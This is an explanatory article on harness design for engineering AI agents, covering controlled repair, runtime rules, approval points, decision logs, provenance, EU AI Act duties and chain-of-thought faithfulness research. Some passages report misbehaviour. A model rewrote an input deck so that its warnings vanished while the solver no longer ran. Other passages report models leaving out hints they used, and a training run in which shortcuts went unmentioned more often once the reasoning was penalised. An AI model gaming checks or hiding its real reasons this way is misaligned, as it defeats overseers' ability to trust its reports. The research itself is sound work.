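The test was small, and its 20 successes out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 100%. The researchers had also used both problems while developing the rules, so the experiment shows that code can prevent errors they had already seen but gives little idea of performance on a new problem. A harder demonstration added rock deformation and three faults with friction, and it passed every check in its one reported run. None of the faults opened or slipped, so that run did not test sliding.

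Building inputs with code also worked better in a smaller test with another simulator, OpenFOAM. One heat-transfer case needed 56 files that were consistent with each other. The model produced no runnable case in five attempts, even with a complete working example to follow. All five attempts ran after code supplied the missing files.

The harness's checks have gaps too. The researchers put seven faults into a valid deck, one at a time, with the input checks turned off. Two of the faulty simulations ran and passed the physics checks. One had a negative density for solid rock, which the input checks normally catch. The other made the sealing layer above the reservoir as permeable as the reservoir itself. Catching that requires comparing each layer with the request. One permeability check passes if any value in the deck is within a factor of 12 of the requested one, so it cannot show that the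 right layer has the right value.

### Controlled local repair

Another failure during development led to the harness's repair rules. The model rewrote a whole deck to remove warnings about events, the entries that schedule what the simulator does. The warnings disappeared because the new deck no longer contained the event that ran the solver, so GEOS exited without calculating a single time step.

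Taverniers and colleagues replaced this kind of rewriting with what they call controlled local repair. For a deck that the user supplies, it works like this:

1. The harness looks for a standard correction for the error and applies it if there is one.
2. Otherwise, the model receives the request, the deck and the error messages, and proposes one edit. It has to name the exact attribute or element it wants to change, and it can delete an element only if nothing else refers to it.
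3. Code makes the edit on a copy of the deck, then checks the structure, the physical constraints and whether required content is still there.
4. If a check fails, the harness discards the copy and keeps the current deck.
5. If the edit passes, GEOS runs again, and the result has to meet the usual conditions for acceptance.

The harness does not try the same edit again when the same error returns in the same place. It allows at most 20 corrections, or two when a finished simulation fails its checks, and then passes unresolved errors to a person. The model can revise more of a deck that it wrote itself, but the harness rejects a version that loses, for example, a type of solver or all the wells.

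The researchers tested repair on three faults: two broken references and a missing table whose values were in the request. Each fault stopped the simulation when repair was off. With repair on, a single edit fixed each one, and the harness accepted the results. Repair left two valid decks unchanged. The researchers had chosen faults that suited the existing repair methods, so the test does not show how often repair would work on other faults.

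A small edit can still be dangerous. Changing the beam's load from 10 to 7 kN/m alters only one number, but it makes the IPE 220 pass. The agent's builder should therefore also list the values a repair may never change, such as loads, supports and design limits.

Standard corrections also carry risks. *CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of repairing scripts for the Ansys solver on 50 simple tasks, with three runs of each. The harness, not the model, counted the retries.

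| Repair method | Maximum solver runs | Completed | Mean human score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 69.3% | 2.74 |
| Four fixed rules | 2 | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Model rewrites the script | 4 | 92.7% | 3.59 |

The model had more attempts than the fixed rules, which may explain part of its lead. "Completed" meant only that the run produced an image. One fixed rule doubles the element size when meshing fails, and another switches to the last available load step when a result is missing. Either change can let the run produce an image, but a coarser mesh is less accurate and an earlier load step may not include the full load. A harness that uses such corrections should mark the result and repeat the mesh study.

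### Rules that apply while the agent runs

A harness can test every action against written rules before it happens. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One of their examples covers untrusted websites:

- Trigger: the agent is about to run Python code.
- Check: the program requests an address that is not on an approved list, and it writes out what it receives.
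- Response: the agent stops, and a person inspects the program.

The researchers gave an agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. In the category for risky websites, the rules stopped all 26 programs the agent tried to run, and the researchers judged none of them harmless. The rules for unsafe deserialisation, which means turning stored data back into program objects without proper safeguards, stopped 24 programs, all of them harmless. Across all the categories, the rules stopped 333 of 422 programs, and 58 of the stopped programs (17%) were harmless. Because all the instructions were risky, the false-alarm rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

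Wang and colleagues also tested rules for a simulated household robot. With the rules in place, the share of dangerous tasks it carried out fell from as high as 79% to zero in all ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the robot's rules, those rules missed 29% of the hazards.

An engineer could write a similar rule for the beam. The trigger is a request to start the solver. The check compares the total load in the input file with the 60 kN in the load schedule. If the totals differ, the harness refuses to start the solver and reports both totals. The rule would stop the model with the missing permanent load, but not one that puts all 60 kN at midspan.

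The wording of a rule matters when information is missing. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) distinguish preconditions, which block an action until something is true, from prohibitions, which block it while something is true. If nobody has recorded whether an engineer approved the loads, "run only if an engineer has approved the loads" blocks the solver, but "do not run if an engineer has rejected the loads" lets it start. Their system also takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so a claim by the model that the user has agreed has no effect.

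Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written company policies into rules, and many of the first versions did not work. One policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, but the resulting rule blocked every tool, including the ones that authenticate customers. An engineering rule that requires a mesh check before any tool runs would likewise block the mesh checker. Simple automatic tests found structural faults like this in 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer.

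Other rules ran as written but had the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule blocked requests when the bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule on recordings of successful runs, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was correct for another tool, where it refused none of 44 calls. Before using its own rules, an engineering firm could replay them on past projects that were done correctly.

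After these corrections, the rules reduced violations in simulated customer service. The share of data-changing actions that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Task success stayed about the same or improved.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further and prove that their harness applies its rules correctly. They write the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The harness allows an action only if four conditions hold:

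- At least one permission covers the action.
- Every requirement that applies is met.
- No prohibition applies.
- The harness can evaluate all the evidence without an error.

The proof shows that the harness never allows an action that breaks the formal rules. In customer-service tests with five Qwen models, unguarded agents took at least 33 actions that the rules forbade, while guarded agents took none. The overall success rate was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that is not statistically significant.

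The rules can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, they can require the agent to read a record before changing it, or allow an operation only once. If a tool does not report whether an operation succeeded, the harness treats the operation as used and still counts it against the budget. This would prevent an engineering agent from resubmitting a large simulation that may still be running.

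Refusals work better when they include a reason. When the harness returned the broken rule and a hint with each refusal, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The agents also corrected and completed 48 of the refused actions, up from 34 with bare refusals.

Very strict permissions can prevent an agent from doing much of its legitimate work. In a separate security test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks involved changing data. In telecom, where few tasks involved changing data, the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

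The proof holds only if the harness receives accurate information and every important action goes through it. The proof also does not show whether the formal rules match the written policy. Two other systems use proofs at different points. *Tether* (2026) proves that a set of rules preserves chosen safety properties through any sequence of allowed actions. *Soteria* (2026) checks before a plan starts that every tool call meets its preconditions, the plan cannot get stuck and every possible path obeys the rules.

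None of these proofs shows that a design is right. If a rule lets the agent release a beam once it passes the deflection check, the harness can prove that the agent obeyed the rule even when the agent releases the IPE 220 with the missing permanent load. Taking the load from the brief would prevent this error, but the proof would depend on someone having copied the load schedule correctly. A proof also doesn't give the share of released designs that are wrong, which is a statistical question.

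### Where to place approval points

An approval point makes the agent stop until a person agrees. If there are too many approval points, people spend most of their time approving correct work. One of the faulty rules that Yu and colleagues found would have required the agent to get the customer's approval before looking up a flight's status.

Taverniers and colleagues measured the problem with an optional AI critic that decided which decks needed human review. They tested it on 12 faulty decks and 12 valid ones. It found all 12 faults, but it also sent 11 of the 12 valid decks to a person. At those rates, if 10 of every 100 decks were faulty, the critic would send about 93 to a reviewer, and 11% of those would be faulty. Reviewing all 100 would be hardly more work. The researchers had decided in advance that the critic should approve at least 11 of the 12 valid decks. If it had done so and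 still found every fault, a reviewer would see about 18 decks, more than half of them faulty. They left the critic out of their main experiments.

Approval is most useful for decisions that later checks take for granted and for actions that the harness cannot undo. The beam needs three approval points:

- Before the first solver run, an engineer compares the agent's list of loads, supports and limits with the brief.
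- If the agent later wants to change anything on that list, it has to ask again.
- Before anyone issues drawings or orders steel, an engineer approves the final design. The harness can restore an old input file, but it cannot take back an order.

The choice between an IPE 220 and an IPE 240 does not need its own approval, because the code check covers it once the loads are right.

Each approval should apply only to what the person saw. Sankar and colleagues tie it to the exact action, its arguments and the current state of the data, and let the agent use it only once. Yu and colleagues also require a new approval before the agent retries a failed action. For the beam, the harness could fingerprint the approved load list, just as it can fingerprint a tested file, and block the solver from starting if the list has changed.

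A harness should sometimes stop even when the model could find a way around the problem. In one test, Taverniers and colleagues asked for a combination of a fault and a well that GEOS cannot simulate, and ruled out the alternatives. The harness detected the conflict and sent the request to a person before writing a deck. A harness should do the same if the beam's brief gives no permanent load, because any number the model supplied would be a guess.

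## Recording decisions so that an engineer can reconstruct them

Two years after an agent chooses an IPE 240 for a beam, an engineer may ask why. The agent's explanation must let that engineer reconstruct the decision, challenge it and run it again. To reconstruct it, the engineer needs to know what the agent chose and which inputs it used. To challenge it, the engineer needs to find the assumption or number that would change the choice if it were wrong. To run it again, the engineer must be able to send the same input file through the same version of the solver and get the same deflection.

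An engineer can reconstruct a decision from a record without access to the model's internal workings. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, built a decision-support system on this principle. It shows the inputs, the options, how it applied its criteria and why it selected one option, but leaves the model opaque. Such a record does not prove that the model's stated reasons are the real ones, but an engineer can still check a recorded load against a drawing.

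### Why the trace is not enough

A trace holds the messages, tool calls and tool results of a run. It is worth keeping, but it is a poor record of decisions, mainly because omissions leave no entry in it. When the agent leaves the permanent load of 3 kN/m off the beam, the trace contains a valid tool call with 7 kN/m and a valid result of 20.3 mm, but nothing to show that a load is missing.

A trace also mixes current values with abandoned ones. After the agent changes the section, the trace contains both 29.0 mm and 20.6 mm, and the reader has to work out which belongs to the final design. If the agent saved both models under one file name, the second overwrote the first and nobody can run the first again.

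The order of events also doesn't show what justified a decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agent runs, separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, an agent might take a total floor load of 7 kN/m from a note it finds from an earlier project. The trace would show that the agent read the note just before it set the load, but the note is not evidence about the current building.

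People make some decisions outside the trace, for example by telephone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions miss many serious failures, because those failures come from unclear delegation, weak oversight and poor repair between people and the AI system.

### What a decision log holds

A decision log has one entry for each engineering decision instead of one for each tool call. The log for the beam has separate entries for the supports, the loads, the deflection limit and the section. When a decision changes, the log keeps the old entry and adds a new one that names the entry it replaces.

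| Field | What it records | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The line of the brief or code that the decision must satisfy | To judge whether the agent solved the right problem |
| Options considered | Each option and how it performed | To see whether the agent overlooked a better one |
| Option chosen | The choice and what decided it | To know what later steps rely on |
| Assumptions and their source | Every input value and where it came from | To find a wrong, missing or invented input |
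| Evidence | Each result, with its file and version | To follow a number back to its calculation |
| Checks | Each check and its result, including checks nobody ran | To know what "passed" covers |
| Failed attempts | Crashes and rejected designs, and what changed after each | To notice a repair that removed something |
| Versions | The language model, solver, tools and rules | To run the calculation again |
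| Approver | Who agreed to what, when, and on which version | To know whom to ask, and whether the design changed afterwards |

The harness should fill in most of these fields. It can copy results from the solver's files, count the attempts and read the version numbers. The model should write only what exists nowhere else, such as the options it weighed and its reason for choosing one. If the model writes the whole log, any misunderstanding it has of the brief will probably appear there too.

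Input values need labels showing where they came from, because a default can look exactly like a value from the brief. For example, Upadhyay and Reinhart's system may choose an aluminium alloy when the user names no material. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they audited their structural engineering agent's instructions. They revised the guidance for a concrete design code to separate the inputs each check needs from placeholder values, which cannot be used to conclude that a design complies.

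The checks field needs more values than "pass" and "fail". In their tests, Qin and colleagues also use "inapplicable" when a task does not call for the check, and "unavailable" when it does but no result exists. They count an unavailable check as a failure. A reader of the beam's log should likewise be able to tell a shear check that passed from one that nobody ran.

The log should include failed attempts because a repair can remove something the design needs. In the climate study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted the runoff step. A log entry listing what the repair changed would show the deletion, even though the final workflow looks complete on its own.

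### The entry for the beam

The following entry records the change from IPE 220 to IPE 240. The names, file names and version numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry 7 (replaces entry 6, IPE 220) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Lightest IPE section that deflects at most span/250 = 24 mm under permanent plus imposed load (brief, page 4) |
| Options considered | IPE 220: 26.2 kg/m, 29.0 mm. IPE 240: 30.7 kg/m, 20.6 mm |
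| Option chosen | IPE 240, the next section up in the standard range and the first to meet the limit |
| Assumptions and their source | Span 6 m and ends free to rotate (drawing S-101). Permanent load 3 kN/m and imposed load 7 kN/m (brief, page 3). Steel stiffness 210 GPa (tool default). The 3 kN/m covers the extra 0.04 kN/m that the heavier section weighs (model's assumption) |
| Evidence | 20.6 mm in beam-r2.out, from beam-r2.inp, fingerprint 4c1e |
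| Checks | Deflection: pass, margin 0.14. Reactions total 60 kN, from the brief: pass. Bending, shear and sideways buckling: no result |
| Failed attempts | beam-r1: IPE 220, 29.0 mm, margin −0.21. Only the section differs between r1 and r2 |
| Versions | Language model, release of 3 November 2026. Beam tool 1.4. Section table 7. Rule set 12 |
| Approver | Loads, supports and limit: M. Sørensen, 1 December 2026, load list 2. Section: no approval needed. Final design: pending |

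A reader can challenge this entry without opening the trace. For instance, the model made the assumption about the beam's own weight, so it is worth checking. If it is wrong, the deflection rises by about 0.1 mm, which does not change the choice. The three missing results matter more because the beam is not ready to order without them.

If the agent leaves out the permanent load, the IPE 220 passes at once and the agent never writes entry 7. The log then ends with the choice of the IPE 220, and that entry looks cleaner than the one above because it shows no failed attempts.

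To expose the error, the harness should fill in the "assumptions and their source" field from the input check, which compares a list that a person made from the brief with the solver's input file. If the model fills in the field, it will probably list the span, the supports and the imposed load, each with a correct source, and the entry won't show that anything was omitted.

| Item | Source | Value in the brief | Value in the solver's input file |
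|---|---|---|---|
| Span | Drawing S-101 | 6 m | 6 m |
| Ends | Drawing S-101 | free to rotate | free to rotate |
| Permanent load | Brief, page 3 | 3 kN/m | none |
| Imposed load | Brief, page 3 | 7 kN/m | 7 kN/m |

The third row shows the missing load. A reader who overlooks it there can still notice it from the requirement field, which states that the deflection is needed under both loads. The same layout would have exposed the wrong period that o4-mini entered in the climate study.

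### Making later steps read the record

When the harness writes a log alongside the work, the agent may calculate with one value while the log shows another. StructureClaw, which Qin and colleagues published in July 2026, prevents this by making the records part of the workflow. Every later step must read recorded artifacts, which are stored pieces of engineering work such as a structural model, a set of results or a report, instead of the conversation.

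After the beam's second run, the conversation contains two sections and two deflections. A model that writes its report from the conversation could pair the IPE 240 with 29.0 mm. Under StructureClaw's rule, the work goes as follows:

1. The modelling step stores the beam, with its loads, supports and units, as a numbered revision.
2. The validation step reads that revision and links its findings to it.
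3. The solver runs only on a valid stored model, and the result keeps a link to the model and the solver that produced it.
4. The report takes its numbers from the stored result. If no result exists, the report has nothing to quote.

Each artifact also records what produced it, its warnings and the earlier artifacts it depends on. The system can calculate a fingerprint from those dependencies, so a code check that still refers to the IPE 220 is easy to find after the section changes. When someone changes the model, the system creates a new revision and keeps the old one unchanged.

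The rule keeps each number attached to its calculation, but it does not guard against wrong inputs. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their records do not prove a design correct or show that the validation rules are complete.

The system's evaluation used 150 scenarios in three groups of 50. The first group contains complete written requests, the second contains requests with missing, conflicting or invalid information, and the third contains drawings that the agent has to turn into structural models. Nine agent configurations, each with a different language model, attempted the first two groups, and six attempted the third. Each configuration had three trials per scenario, and a trial succeeded only if it passed every required check.

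Qin and colleagues also tested the complete written requests in a restricted condition, where the agent had only general structural guidance and guidance for the requested analysis. Of the 1,350 outcomes in that condition, 87.0% passed the check on the structural model artifact, but only 22.0% passed every required check, compared with 82.9% for the full system.

Most of the gap between 87.0% and 22.0% arises because the first check only counts the model's nodes and elements, so a beam without its permanent load would pass. A stricter check compares the model with a reference, including the supports and the size of every load, and allows loads to differ by up to 5%. Only 25.0% of the restricted outcomes passed it, compared with 84.1% for the full system, so a stored model is weak evidence that the model is right.

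The stricter check may also reject valid models. It requires the same nodes and elements as the reference, but Qin and colleagues note that a valid model can divide a structure differently. The share of usable models in the restricted condition may therefore be higher than 22.0%.

| Language model | Restricted, every check passed | Full system, every check passed | Full system, all three trials passed |
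|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 36.7% | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.0% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.0% | 88.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.3% | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| All nine | 22.0% | 82.9% | 67.3% |

The comparison cannot isolate what caused the improvement, because the full system differs from the restricted one in how it selects guidance, what it knows about each type of structure, which artifacts it expects and how it guides validation. Both conditions ran in the same environment, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the rule about reading artifacts. In a further test with GLM-5.2, Qin and colleagues replaced StructureClaw's agent loop with OpenClaw, a general-purpose one, and kept the engineering tools. Success again rose from 36.7% in the restricted condition to 96.7% with full guidance, which suggests that the guidance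 matters more than the loop. The benchmark scores the agent's runs and does not test how well an engineer could reconstruct a decision from the stored artifacts.

The runs were not repeatable, even though all the agent models used a temperature of 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. If the runs had been repeatable, each model would have passed or failed a given scenario in all three trials, and the last two columns of the table would be equal. Those columns differ by 15.6 points over all nine models. The log therefore has to keep the input file itself. An engineer can repeat a calculation from that file and a known solver version, but cannot count on the same prompt and model version to produce the same file again.

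A log must also record a decision to stop, because a run with no analysis in it could mean either that the agent sensibly refused or that it crashed. In scenarios with faulty requests, the benchmark credits stopping only when there is positive evidence, such as a question to the user about the missing information. StructureClaw therefore distinguishes four endings: the work is complete, the agent needs information, the input is invalid, or a required tool is unavailable. In the faulty-request scenarios, 82.6% of outcomes passed every check.

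Storing the results of separate checks also helps to locate failures. On the drawings, the overall success rate was 53.2%. The agents recognised the type of structure in 79.8% of the applicable outcomes, but matched the reference model in only 53.5%. Someone building such an agent could conclude that the difficulty lies in recovering the exact geometry, supports and loads, and focus human review on those.

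### Provenance standards

Provenance is the chain of recorded links from a result back to the inputs, versions and steps that produced it. The general standard for describing such links is PROV-DM, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens, such as a solver run. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, so the engineer and the language model both count. Relations connect the elements. For the beam, the record would contain links such as these:

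- The solver run used beam-r2.inp.
- The solver run generated beam-r2.out.
- The input file beam-r2.inp derives from beam-r1.inp and load list 2.
- M. Sørensen is responsible for the approval of load list 2.

Software can follow the links in both directions. A reviewer who doubts the 20.6 mm can trace it back to the load list. If the client raises the imposed load to 8 kN/m, the harness can follow the links forward from the load list and identify every result that needs recalculating.

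PROV-DM predates LLM agents. In 2025, Souza and colleagues introduced PROV-AGENT, which extends PROV-DM to record an agent's interactions with its model and tools in the same graph as the rest of the workflow. OpenTelemetry, another standard, describes events in a distributed computer system. Its records can show when a tool ran and how long it took, which helps in finding faults, but they do not link a load to the page of the brief it came from.

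These links mostly describe how something came about. The June 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues adds a second layer for evidence. They call the full graph of a run its execution provenance, which includes reasoning steps, tool calls, documents, stored memories and messages between agents. A narrower view keeps only the links that show whether evidence supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim, or supplied its content. If a claim took content from a document but nobody recorded whether the document supports it, the link counts as a candidate in this view. In the example of the note from an earlier project, the 7 kN/m would have a candidate link but no established support, so the reviewer would know where to look.

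The survey covers 71 works and identifies three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as verification, debugging and error recovery. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets it catalogues evaluates the complete chain from source to result. Few works report protecting traces from alteration. The survey may have missed relevant systems because it started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, and no independent second reader checked its classifications. Still, the lack of a benchmark for the complete chain matters to a buyer, because a vendor who advertises "full traceability" probably has no accepted test result to support the claim. A firm can run a modest test itself by giving a finished log to an engineer who did not see the run and asking for the final deflection and the source of every load.

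### Recording why one option won

Provenance can show which file a beam's 20.6 mm deflection came from without showing why the agent chose that beam's section over another. Research on design rationale addressed this problem long before LLM agents existed. In one of its methods, Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), designers record the question they face, the possible answers and the criteria for judging them. For the beam, the question is which section to use, the options are the IPE 220 and the IPE 240, and the criteria are deflection and weight. The IPE 220 is lighter but deflects too much. If a later engineer learns that a ceiling below can tolerate only 15 mm of deflection, they can see from the entry which criterion has changed and that neither option now meets it.

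Pehlke and Jansen describe work by Schmidt and colleagues that gives language models three roles in QOC. The model can suggest options and criteria, assess options alongside people, or produce and assess the whole structure itself. In each case, the system logs every option and assessment, so a reader can follow the decision even when no person took part.

The agent should write down its options and criteria before it sees the results. Otherwise it can fill them in afterwards and add weak alternatives to make its choice look good. The harness can enforce this order by blocking the solver from starting until the criteria are logged.

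A well-documented decision can still be a bad one. Pehlke and Jansen analyzed a logistics problem 100 times using a system designed to record factors and influences in inspectable tables, with GPT-5 as the default model. On average, the system's factors matched only 55.5% of the 26 factors in an earlier study by people. The earlier study may be wrong on some points, but the result shows that the quality of the record and the quality of the analysis need separate checks.

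### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the EU AI Act requires any AI system it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale and monitor its operation. Article 12 sets minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For an engineering system, it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose but does not list fields like the nine above.

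Developers have little official guidance on how to meet the duty. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the planned harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared, covering quality management. The others are still in development.

An engineering AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or be such a product itself. It can also have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act. The most relevant of these for engineers is critical infrastructure, which means the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

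The Commission's draft guidelines define the infrastructure category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its operator must have official status as a critical entity. Examples include a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges and a pressure sensor in a water network. A tool that predicts maintenance needs for a gas pipeline falls outside the category if separate safety systems keep working without it.

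An agent that sizes beams for an ordinary office building therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk rules, although its errors could hurt people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers health and safety. But to be high-risk, the system must also belong to a regulated product or a listed use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview does not mention structural design among its examples. A firm whose agent helps to control a lift or a power grid needs legal advice on its own case.

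The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. The dates now stand as follows.

| Duty or system | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking content from systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety components and products under Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

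Under the amendment, Article 12 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Future aviation rules must also take the act's high-risk requirements into account. A high-risk system already in use before its compliance date comes under the act only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

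The transparency duties in the first two rows come from Article 50 and also apply to systems that are not high-risk. A provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark on generated text and images. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists internal assistants used by properly trained staff among the exceptions to the first duty, which would cover many agents inside engineering firms. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label shows how content was made, not whether it is true or who takes responsibility for it. A marked calculation report can therefore comply with Article 50 without explaining the choice of the IPE 240. A client who wants to reconstruct that choice should ask for the decision log in the contract.

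## Testing whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones

A decision log can record what happened, the evidence for a decision, and the model's stated reason for it. For the beam, the solver ran beam-r2.inp and returned 20.6 mm. The evidence is that this is below the 24 mm limit and that the loads match the brief. The stated reason is that the IPE 240 was the lightest section to meet the limit. An engineer can check the run against the solver's files and the evidence against the brief without trusting the model. How far the engineer can rely on the stated reason depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually determined the decision.

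Faithfulness hardly matters for the choice of the IPE 240, because anyone with a section table can confirm that it is the lightest section that passes. It matters more for judgement calls, such as whether to treat a bolted connection as free to rotate, because a reviewer may use the agent's explanation to decide what to check, or assume that the agent will reason the same way on the next floor.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that the plans and reasons agents give for using tools may be after-the-fact justifications. Researchers often overlook this possibility. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using models' written reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

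### How researchers measure faithfulness

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how information from the input can reach the answer either through the written reasoning or by bypassing it. If it bypasses the reasoning, the text may look sensible but doesn't represent the computation that produced the answer.

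Researchers usually look for a bypass by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they take the hint as the likely cause.
4. They read the reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

Suppose the beam agent finds a note that a similar floor used an IPE 270. It switches from the IPE 240 to the IPE 270 and gives limiting vibration as the reason. If it chooses the IPE 240 whenever the note is absent, the note probably caused the switch, but the agent's explanation doesn't mention it.

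Another method measures how well an explanation predicts behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show an observer a model's answer to one question and ask the observer to predict its answer to a slightly different one. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.30, because the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. A negative gain means that the explanations misled the observer.

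### How often models leave out a hint they used

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models now have successors.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning for 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so for 89.9%, the highest. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

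By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. A log that keeps only the agent's final explanation may lose most of these acknowledgements, so the harness should also save the reasoning text where the provider supplies it.

These rates depend on how researchers classify the texts. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A buyer should therefore ignore small differences between models, especially if different teams measured the rates.

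### Stated reasons in agents

An engineering agent gets much of its information from tools, and models disclose the influence of tool results less often than that of user messages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a user's preferences, such as political views or a tendency to defer to experts. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some cues stated the preference directly, while others were raw emails or notes that required the model to infer it.

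The researchers measured the silent share, which is the share of all answers that followed the cue although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so. It equals f(1 − v), where f is the share of answers that follow the cue and v is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the silent share is 20%. On all 15 models, the silent share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

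Asking the models to name their sources did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told them to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent influence between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that silent influence from user messages increased. A builder should therefore have the harness record every document the agent opens instead of relying on the agent to cite them.

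The tool calls in this experiment were scripted and the cues concerned opinions, so the rates may not apply to loads or materials. But the result makes the note about the IPE 270 more concerning if the agent finds it in a project folder than if the engineer mentions it in the request.

Agents usually carry out the decision they state. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this in simulated poker, where software can calculate a reference action for every hand. When the agent had to write its decision on a labelled line, its action contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program guessed the decision from Haiku's free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4%, largely because the text mentioned several possible actions. This is another reason to give the chosen option its own field in the log.

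The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. Wang asked Haiku to write down its estimates, the rule it was using and its decision. In a third of the errors Wang could analyse, the estimates were plausible and the rule was right, but the decision did not follow from them. In one hand, the rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded a threshold by more than 0.05. Haiku estimated a chance of 0.42 against a threshold of 0.167, then chose not to raise because the hand was marginal. In all but one of 218 such departures from the rule, Haiku was more cautious than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these departures from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

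The beam agent could make the same kind of error by logging that it will choose the lightest section that passes, then choosing a heavier IPE 270 as a precaution. The design would be safe, but the agent would not have followed its logged rule. Ordinary software can catch this by applying the stated rule to the stated values.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may reveal information that the model would lose reward for showing in its final answer, because developers usually avoid training the reasoning directly. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, training rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly.

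*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which that separation accidentally failed, and a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run, so the fall in discussion of shortcuts did not reflect better behaviour. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the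 effect could differ elsewhere.

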